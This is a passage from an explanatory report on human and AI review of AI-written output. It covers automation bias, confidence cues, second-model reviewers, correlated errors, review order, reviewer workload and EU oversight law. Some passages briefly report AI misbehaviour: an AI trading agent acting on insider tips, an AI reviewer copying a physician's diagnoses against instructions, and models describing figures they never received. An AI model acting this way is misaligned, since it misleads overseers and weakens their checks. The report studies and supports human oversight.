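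Current detectors may mark enough errors under favourable conditions. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector marked at least part of 74.9% of the passages that people had labelled as unsupported by a source. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of the misses to mistakes in the human labels. If that is right, the detector found nearly 90% of the genuine cases. The remaining misses included overgeneralisations and claims credited to the wrong source, which a reader skimming unmarked text could easily overlook.

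Highlighting based only on the probability a model assigned to each word has a weaker record. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested it on logic questions and on estimates of the number of beans in a jar. With highlighting, people followed bad advice less often on the logic questions, but they did not get significantly better at telling bad advice from good on either task.

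### Confidence ratings and traffic lights

A confidence rating can sway people even when it carries no information. In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues made the AI's stated certainty as likely to be high for wrong verdicts as for right ones. People still used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% of the time when it was below.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more informative signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They asked 72 physicians trained in AI to assess six written cases, and the physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

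The control group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The light was based on ratings from three models from different families. Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher in the group with the extra cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

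The trial cannot show which cue helped because the same physicians received all of them. The benchmark figure may have made them more cautious in general, or the lights may have drawn their attention to the bad recommendations. One cue could even have done harm that the other outweighed. Separating the effects would have required one group that saw only the benchmark figure and another that saw only the lights. The 7.6 points measure the quality of reasoning, so they can't be converted into the share of bad recommendations the physicians caught.

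If the three models shared ChatGPT's mistake and rated the recommendation highly, the physician would see a green light on a wrong diagnosis. This could be worse than no light, because it would look like independent confirmation and give the physician less reason to examine the case. The calculation for highlighting applies here too, with h as the share of wrong recommendations that get a warning light.

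*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Traffic lights may have a larger or smaller effect than these suggested ratings.

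### Prompts that make people think first

Some designers have tried to slow people down instead of giving them more information. Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs, called cognitive forcing functions, on nutrition decisions in 2021. A common version asks people for their own answer before it shows the AI's. The designs reduced over-reliance, but Zhu and colleagues count them among the methods that did so without making people better at telling good advice from bad. A reviewer who simply becomes more suspicious catches more errors and raises more false alarms. (The section on organising the review considers judging first as a work rule.)

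The experiment by Bo and colleagues had a similar result. All 400 participants answered alone before they saw GPT-4o's advice. Some then saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work out which answer it supported. This group took longer and relied on bad advice less often, but the researchers found no significant improvement in how well they told good advice from bad.

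That ability did improve on the logic questions, but not on the bean estimates, when participants were simply reminded to verify the advice. The result is fragile because the researchers made several comparisons without correcting for their number. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews later research and finds weak and mixed evidence for general warnings. In one experiment, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising.

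More specific prompts may also work better than general ones. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts on 214 people who reviewed an AI system's plans for writing tasks. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort, but participants thought a "what if" prompt was more helpful. A team that chose between displays by reviewers' preferences could therefore pick the wrong one, as in the experiments with reasoning formats and one-sided arguments.

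### Is evidence safer than a verdict?

Irons and colleagues explain their results with an idea from research on automation. Software that gathers information usually helps people, while software that recommends a decision makes them less likely to notice its errors, because they stop examining the case themselves. On this view, passages helped because people still had to decide whether the answer matched them, whereas the explanation gave them a decision that had already been made.

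Earlier experiments fit this account. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 people check facts with AI explanations or with a search engine. People with explanations were faster than those using search and similarly accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing arguments for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance but did not significantly outperform search. Showing explanations and search results together was no better than showing search results alone.

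Another explanation is effort. Lim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people solved mazes with AI advice, for the point that people check an answer only when checking is easy enough. Placing a passage beside a figure makes checking easy, whereas Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make checking seem unnecessary because the answer feels complete.

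Four results count against a simple rule that evidence is safe and verdicts are dangerous.

- Warren and colleagues always showed the AI's verdict, and some people also saw an explanation of it. With the evidence in the same window, explanations did not significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts (32% and 39% with two kinds of explanation, and 36% without). They did reduce reading: 83% of people without explanations opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% of those with them.
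- The traffic lights in the trial with physicians were verdicts, and so were Accenture's orange highlights. Both groups did better than people without them.
- Radiologists performed best with step-by-step explanations, as described above.
- Evidence alone does not always change what people do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, had 26 researchers edit AI-written text with a tool that matched each claim to evidence and showed unsupported claims and omissions. They trusted the AI less than with ordinary citations but did not change its text significantly more. The amount of editing is a crude measure of checking, but the researchers also point to time pressure and a cluttered display.

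The CSIRO experiment cannot settle the question because its displays differed in more than whether they included a verdict. The passages came from the article, but an AI system wrote the explanations and could misstate the article. A cleaner test would give all participants the same passages and also show half the participants a verdict of "supported" or "not supported".

Until someone runs that test, the evidence best supports a narrower rule, that a verdict is most dangerous when the reviewer relies on it instead of checking the source. Reassurance gives the reviewer a reason to skip that check, while a warning prompts it. For the company brief, a sensible display would put the claim that the main region's share was 70% in 2023 next to the filing's table of regional revenue, with the row labels, both years' columns and a link to the full document. It could highlight doubtful claims but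 should leave the others unmarked, not green, with a note that unmarked claims still need checking. If the AI system also offers an explanation, the reviewer should be able to open it only after reading the table.

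## Using a second AI system to help check

A reviewer with the brief and the filing side by side still has up to 200 comparisons to make. An AI reviewer, meaning an AI system that checks another system's output, or its own, for errors, can make them all in minutes. The case for using one is that people and models make different mistakes, so together they could find errors that either would miss alone. This works only if someone can tell which is right when they disagree.

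### What people and models could gain from each other

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions resembled decisions made when overseeing AI systems, such as whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each question in each of three conditions, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

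Without AI help, the groups were right 62.5% of the time and the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 65.3% of the time, but often on different questions.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| **Total** | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A referee who always picked the right answer if either side had it would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. The room for improvement is large partly because the researchers left out datasets on which a test model scored 70% or more.

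Practical referees, which were rules that chose between the two answers by confidence, gained almost nothing. One such rule took the people's answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of AI help. Even with the best rule for each combination, picked after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. One reason is that a model can be consistently wrong. On some unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five, so the rule selected it over the people's correct refusal.

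A document reviewer is in a better position because they can settle disagreements by checking the reference standard. If an AI reviewer reports that the main region's share was 65% in 2023, not 70%, the human reviewer can look up the figure in the filing rather than decide whom to trust. They lose that advantage if they accept the AI's correction without checking it.

### How AI help can displace human corrections

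Shi and colleagues also tested two ways of helping raters before they answered. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each, in random order and without its confidence ratings. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It then split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

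| Accuracy of groups, without help → with help | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions that model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Questions that model got right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because two large effects nearly cancelled out. People with AI help did better on questions the model could already answer and worse on those where it needed correcting. For example, on detailed plans for unsafe robot tasks, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggested answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions.

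Both methods were meant to prevent this, but they often failed. The list of alternatives was meant to help people notice when the model's top suggestion was wrong. When it was wrong and another suggestion was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% of the time on questions about preferred replies. Splitting up the question was meant to leave the hard parts to people, but Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself on questions about cultural knowledge.

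In one case, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The reference answer was that the report was not deceptive, because it disclosed the tips. All three raters who worked without help got this right. The three who saw Sonnet's suggestions were shown both answers, and all chose "deceptive", though they were less confident than the unaided raters.

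The researchers caution that these comparisons do not show that AI help caused the changes. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. For example, only 11 people answered the robot questions without help, while 43 answered them in smaller parts. The two methods also used different models, so the results can't show which method is better. On questions that needed a web search, accuracy fell by 26 points with suggested answers, perhaps partly because the assistant could not search. The overall pattern fits the earlier experiments in which a ready-made answer displaced people's own, but only a randomised trial could show how large the effect is.

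### Correlated errors

The value of a second opinion depends on how often both reviewers are wrong about the same items. The correlation φ (phi) measures this overlap, and is 0 if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if both fail on exactly the same items. Shi and colleagues found a φ of 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. A perfect referee, who always chose the right answer when either reviewer had it, would score 78% to 79% with people and a model, but 74.9% with the two models. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

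Adding more models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example on whether one followed from the other. The reference standard was the majority view of 100 people. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

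The average φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree.

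A test with clearer right answers had a similar result. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) started with 193 correct records of an AI agent's work in a simulated hospital system, where it looked up laboratory results and ordered drugs. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold dose, the wrong patient or a skipped blood test. Six open-weight models then judged each original and copy separately. The score was the share of faulty copies flagged minus the share of matching originals flagged, so a model that flagged everything would score 0. The best model scored 0.81, and all six together scored about 0.85.

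### Pooling findings instead of counting votes

A majority vote discards an error that only one model noticed. Reviewers can catch that error if they check everything that any model flags. In Litvak's test with psychology papers, the best single system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 planted errors, while all the systems together found 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reported a similar result, with the best model finding 71.6% of planted errors and the pooled models finding 83.3%.

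Using several systems produces a long list of comments to check. The 11 systems in Litvak's results table made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper before anyone removed duplicates. He did not measure how many comments were false, and some probably identified real flaws in the original papers. Running the same model three times found no additional planted errors, so the improvement in detection came from using different systems.

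Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%).

Claude's single review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64, with 35 in common. Adding the second model therefore helped, bringing the total to 85. If the two reviews had been independent, they would have shared only about 24 errors and found about 96 in total.

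Part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 documents where every review succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The 56.7% figure comes from the first of three runs, and other mixed pairs found as few as 44.7%. Song used a program to match findings to planted errors. The program could give credit for the right line number alone, and nobody checked its matches by hand.

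### What the AI reviewer can see

In the clinical test, access to the underlying records mattered far more than the number of judges. The table shows how judges instructed to examine each step scored on errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged.

| What the judges saw | Score | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 39% |
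| Also the replies from the patient records | 0.81 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 6% |

Judges who saw only the answer flagged more than half of the correct work and could not tell it from the faulty copies. Showing judges the agent's reasoning did not improve their score overall, and it lowered the score by 0.18 for errors in which the agent misreported a value from the records. Like the explanations for people described in the previous section, the agent's reasoning was a poor substitute for the source.

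Ghafouri also wrote an ordinary program that applied fixed rules, such as whether the agent had looked up the required blood test before ordering a drug. It caught 71% of the planted errors and a majority of the six judges caught 87%, but together they caught 97% because they tended to miss different kinds of errors. The program missed every wrong medical code, all of which the judges caught, but it caught 70% of the misreported values, compared with 35% for the judges. The study has no fair measure of false alarms for the combination, because she had used the same program to select the correct records. For the company brief, the equivalent would be a spreadsheet that recalculates every share and total from the filing's figures, alongside an AI reviewer that has the full filing.

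### People working with AI critics

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The training mostly used programs into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The critic found more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported bugs that did not exist, and versions that made more comments found more real bugs but reported more false ones.

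Some contractors started from the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, so they contributed mainly by filtering the list.

That filtering is still needed. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals. The top-rated human reviewer's criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time, and the AI reviewers' criticisms were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often, although the AI reviewers raised more significant issues. When the AI conference AAAI added AI reviews to its human ones, 49.4% of survey respondents agreed that the AI review had missed points a person would probably have caught, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026).

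Checking an AI reviewer is no easier than checking other output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest.

Another approach is to have two AI systems debate in front of a person. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft. Participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

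This weakly supports asking for the case against a claim as well as the case for it. The debate group started less accurate than the other group, and its final score was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, which is too few to be sure of a nine-point difference in final accuracy. Debate also did not reliably help when weaker AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

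### Using an AI reviewer on a document

The evidence favors using a capable model from a different developer and giving it the sources. For the company brief, that means attaching the full annual report, the loan agreement and the original request along with the brief. A reviewer with access to only one model should at least start a new conversation. In Song's experiment, a second round of review in the same conversation scored significantly worse than a review in a new one on a measure that combines errors found and false alarms.

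The reviewer should ask for the location and evidence of each suspected error instead of a verdict on the whole document. A useful finding quotes the claim, gives the page and line of the filing, and states how the two differ. A verdict can leave out problems that the model detected. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed an agent's work as safe, and nine mentioned that a reported value contradicted the patient's record. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion.

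The reviewer then has to open the cited page, because many warnings will be false. If 1% of the clinical agent's actions were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be real; if 5% were faulty, 63% would be. Some false warnings come from the checking model's outdated knowledge. In Song's experiment, about 9% of the outside models' false warnings seemed to reflect their own training data, and most of those were claims that a real tool or feature did not exist. A model could also reject a correct revenue figure because its training data contains the one from before the company restated its accounts.

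On high-stakes items, the person should reach a judgement before seeing the AI reviewer's findings. For the brief, the person could calculate the regional shares and list the lawsuits and debts first. A second reviewer helps because its mistakes are separate from the person's, and judging first keeps them as separate as possible. This advice rests more on that reasoning than on direct evidence, since Shi and colleagues suggest judging first but did not test it.

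Finally, a claim may still be wrong even if an AI reviewer raises no objection to it. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and asked two older open-weight models to review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when also told to cross-check figures and claims. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models had never received, so even a detailed review was not evidence that the model had checked anything. Newer models do much better, but GPT-5.5 still missed 29 of Litvak's 100 errors, and no system found the seven omissions mentioned earlier.

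Suppose an AI reviewer goes through the brief's 200 claims and flags 7 of the 10 wrong ones and 10 of the 190 correct ones. Of the 183 claims it doesn't flag, three are wrong, or 1 in 61. Under the earlier rule, a one-minute lookup is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 1 in 590, so every unflagged claim still needs a check. The AI reviewer would have to catch about 97% of the errors, with the same number of false alarms, to bring the risk below that level, and someone would have to measure its catch rate on similar documents.

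## Organising the review: order, second readers and authority

A team that checks AI-written company briefs has to decide who judges a brief first, whether a second person reads it, how many briefs each reviewer handles, and who can stop one from going to the client. Experiments with doctors and recruiters directly address order and effort. There is less evidence on second readers and authority, and most of it comes from other kinds of work.

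### Who judges first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 US physicians diagnose up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. They randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using only conventional resources such as Google and medical databases. These physicians then pasted the case and their answers into the AI system and could revise their answers after reading its response. The system also compared the two sets of answers and gave criticisms of each diagnosis. Physicians who did not know the source of each answer scored it on a 19-point scale.

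| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI's answer | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who judged the case before seeing the AI's answer. The study had no separate group without AI, so part of these physicians' rise to 82% may come from taking a second look at the case. The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The abstract's 90% for the AI alone seems to be the median.

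This trial therefore does not support judging first, which the previous section recommended for high-stakes items. One likely reason is that the AI scored higher than the physicians, so moving towards its answers tended to raise their scores. A reviewer's main job is to find the cases where the AI is wrong, and the trial provides little evidence about those. Among physicians who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's answer and fell in 12.

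The order also affected the AI, even though it had been instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues later examined 58 of its responses, half from each group. When the AI had already received a physician's three diagnoses, its own list contained all three 48% of the time. When it had not, its list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case 3% of the time. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample covered only two of the six cases, and the researchers did not test whether the AI's answers became less accurate. But an AI that repeats the physician's diagnoses is no longer giving an independent second opinion, and the physician may take its agreement as confirmation.

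A team can avoid this by giving the person and the AI the same material separately and then comparing their findings. For the company brief, the AI reviewer would receive the brief and the filing but not the human reviewer's notes. Telling the AI to ignore the notes is not enough, as the trial shows. Judging first may take a little longer. Physicians who judged first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others, and the gap grew to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions.

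### Too little care and too little trust

In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people take less care when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each applicant had done on a mathematics test. Recruiters worked either without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was, practised with feedback, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

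Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and followed its recommendations more often. Their decisions were slightly less accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only on a scale that accounted for their confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimated the share of correct decisions from the paper's results.

| | AI alone | Recruiters |
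|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 72.3% |
| Less accurate AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| More accurate AI | 85% | 74.4% |

On these estimates, recruiters with the better AI did slightly better than those with no AI. Collins quotes a popular account of the experiment, from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in which they did worse.

The recruiters did much worse than the AI, however. They would have been right about 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but they were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have overruled it wrongly in about 11 more cases per 100 than they overruled it rightly. They put in less effort and still trusted the AI too little, so Collins argues that they would have done better fully "asleep". Dell'Acqua also presents a mathematical model in which distrust of AI never does harm, but it assumes that anyone who makes an effort reaches the right answer, and the recruiters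 often did not. Experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones with the 75% AI, but worse with the 85% AI.

It is also unclear what made the recruiters less careful. The description of the better AI gave a higher accuracy figure, but it also mentioned "a few" mistakes, while the other description mentioned "some". Collins suspects the wording mattered more than the number. If he is right, a team could keep the better system and describe it more cautiously.

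Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's estimated probability of disease, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The reference standard was the combined judgement of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but they did no better on average with its predictions. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight. They did better with the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

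Giving good information too little weight should still leave people better off than not having it. The harm came from a second mistake, treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence when it came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the probability of disease to 75%, or odds of three to one. The AI also reports 75%, based on the same shadow. A radiologist who counts this as new evidence multiplies the odds to nine to one, a probability of 90%, when it should have stayed at 75%. A document reviewer could make the same mistake when an AI reviewer agrees with their reading of an ambiguous table heading.

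Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. For a document, leaving a claim to the AI alone means accepting it unchecked, which makes sense only where the error rate is too low to justify checking.

The right remedy depends on which mistake reviewers make. If they accept wrong claims, it may help to have them judge first or to require a page reference for every claim they accept. If they mostly overrule correct claims, a general push for more scepticism will make the problem worse, and the team should require evidence before anyone changes a claim.

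Suppose a reviewer changes 12 of the 200 claims in the brief, and the filing shows that 3 of the 12 had been wrong and 9 had been right. Telling this reviewer to trust the AI less would probably lead them to spoil more correct claims. But if the brief originally contained 10 wrong claims, the reviewer also missed 7, so telling them to trust the AI more would not help either. This reviewer can't tell right claims from wrong ones, and needs easier access to the filing or more knowledge of accounting.

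### Second readers

A second reader is most useful when the two readers miss different errors. The second reader should therefore not know the first reader's verdict, work from the original filing rather than the first reader's notes, and record a verdict before the two talk. A tick beside a figure could influence the second reader much as the suggested mark influenced the Greek teachers. Two readers who consult the same AI reviewer aren't fully independent either, since its mistakes may mislead both.

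Suppose each reader catches 70% of errors when working alone, and the brief contains 10. One reader lets 3 through. If the two readers' misses are unrelated, both miss an error 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, and about one error escapes. In practice some errors are hard for everyone. If the correlation φ between their misses is 0.4, about the level that Shi and colleagues found between people and a model, both miss an error

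0.3² + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 17%

of the time, and nearly two errors escape. False alarms also add up. If each reader wrongly flags 5.3% of correct claims, and these mistakes are unrelated, together they flag about 19 of the 190 correct claims instead of 10.

These figures assume that each person reads as carefully as they would alone. If both relax because someone else is checking, and each catches 55% of errors instead of 70%, the pair misses 30% at the same correlation, as many as one careful reader would miss alone.

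There is some evidence that people relax when others share the work. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, ran six role-play experiments with 1,370 people on why employees fail to check AI output. In one, participants imagined scheduling appointments with an AI assistant, either independently or as part of a closely linked team. The more complacent people were, the less willing they were to oversee the AI, and this link was stronger in the team scenario. Wright (2026), in *The silent threat of AI complacency*, describes the attitude as assuming that "someone else will catch it". The experiment measured only what people said they were willing to do in an imagined job, so it can't show how many more errors a real second reader would miss.

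In the 1990s Adam Porter and colleagues randomly varied how many developers inspected each piece of code on a commercial software project. Teams of four did not find significantly more defects than teams of two. This suggests that the benefit of adding readers falls quickly, though the experiment can't show whether readers on the same team missed the same defects or each took less care. The result applies only partly to documents, because understanding a program takes judgement, whereas looking up a revenue figure is more mechanical. A second lookup might catch a simple slip that a second reading of code would not.

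Academic peer review shows that several readers can all miss an error that a quick lookup would expose. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted by two leading computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI system had probably invented. Perhaps none of the reviewers thought looking up references was their job.

For the company brief, each criterion should therefore have one named person responsible for it. An independent second reader is best reserved for the critical criteria, such as the regional shares and the list of lawsuits. Each reader should sign a separate verdict, so that anyone investigating a missed error can see who passed it.

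### More work than reviewers can check

Review can also become a formality because there is too much of it. Naito describes the limit with a simple condition:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Suppose two reviewers can each spend six hours a day checking briefs, so C is 12 hours. At one minute per claim, a brief with 200 claims takes 3 hours 20 minutes (L), so they can fully check three a day. If the AI system produces 12 briefs a day (V), checking them all fully would take 40 hours, and the reviewers have time for only 30% of that work. They can leave most briefs unread or skim them all. If every brief still needs a signature, they will probably skim.

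The team may not notice that reviewers are missing more errors, because it sees only the errors they catch. Suppose the briefs contain 100 errors a month and reviewers catch 70. If the number of briefs and errors doubles and the catch rate falls to 35%, reviewers still catch 70. The team's records look the same, but missed errors have risen from 30 to 130 a month.

Research cited by Naito provides some evidence that less time means weaker review. When promotions reduced the hours patent examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

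Hiring more reviewers may only delay overload. If the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and hiring adds a fixed number of people, the workload eventually exceeds capacity. With 30% annual growth and no further hiring, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by about 2.6 years, because 1.3^2.6 is roughly 2. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review. An institution would score each submission by features that a program can count, such as pages and citations, and make submissions above a cap wait. In simulations, this delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. The advantage disappeared in most simulations if the effect on workload wore off within about six years.

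The proposal is theoretical, and its numbers depend on assumed growth rates. It is for institutions such as patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit material. A company that produces its own briefs can produce fewer, but the condition V × L ≤ C applies to any team, and a manager can check it with a timer and a calendar. When a team can't meet it, the extra briefs should wait or go out labelled "not reviewed", because signing a skimmed brief misleads the client.

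Le and Kunz attribute people's failure to check AI output mainly to a lack of accountability. In one of their experiments, people played marketing employees who approved or rejected four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts contained errors. One said the shop was open around the clock, and the other promised free shipping on every order, although only orders above $50 qualified. Some participants read that they had to check thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look.

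People who felt less accountable were more complacent, and more complacent people accepted the wrong posts more often. But this evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. There was no significant direct link between accountability and accepting the wrong posts, and the analysis used people's own ratings of how accountable they felt instead of the randomly assigned instructions, so other differences between people may explain the pattern.

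Another of the experiments used a refund request in which the AI's report left out a missing charger. Low accountability was most clearly associated with complacency when the procedure was complicated and participants also had several urgent tasks. But participants only read about those tasks, and a real time limit in Shaw and Nave's experiment had no clear effect on how often people followed wrong advice.

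According to Wright, the researchers recommend giving one person responsibility for monitoring the AI, adding review checkpoints and reducing the number of simultaneous tasks. These steps are sensible, but the experiments did not test whether any of them helps employees catch more errors.

### The power to stop an output

A reviewer who finds an error needs to be able to act on it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that software can carry on even after a review records a rejection. A review can block the next step only if that step requires approval. A team can test this by having a reviewer reject a brief and seeing whether it still reaches the client. Reviewers also need permission to miss a deadline. Without it, they may have formal authority to stop a brief but be unable to do so in practice. Naito uses the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral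 crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without having real control over it.

European law will require this kind of power for some systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for filtering job applications (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). An AI-written brief about a company would probably fall outside that category.

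The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed its high-risk obligations, which were due to start in August 2026. The changes took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for standalone systems, which include recruitment software, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products.

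The awareness duty falls on the companies that provide these systems. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. General warnings have a weak record, which supports that criticism. The passage on automation bias also covers only relying on AI too much, not relying on it too little. A warning against over-reliance could have led the radiologists, and the recruiters with the better AI, to make worse decisions.

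## Training people to find errors

Training in AI can mean a lecture on how language models work, a warning that they make mistakes, a list of the tasks a particular system does badly, or practice on outputs with known errors. These differ so much that a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

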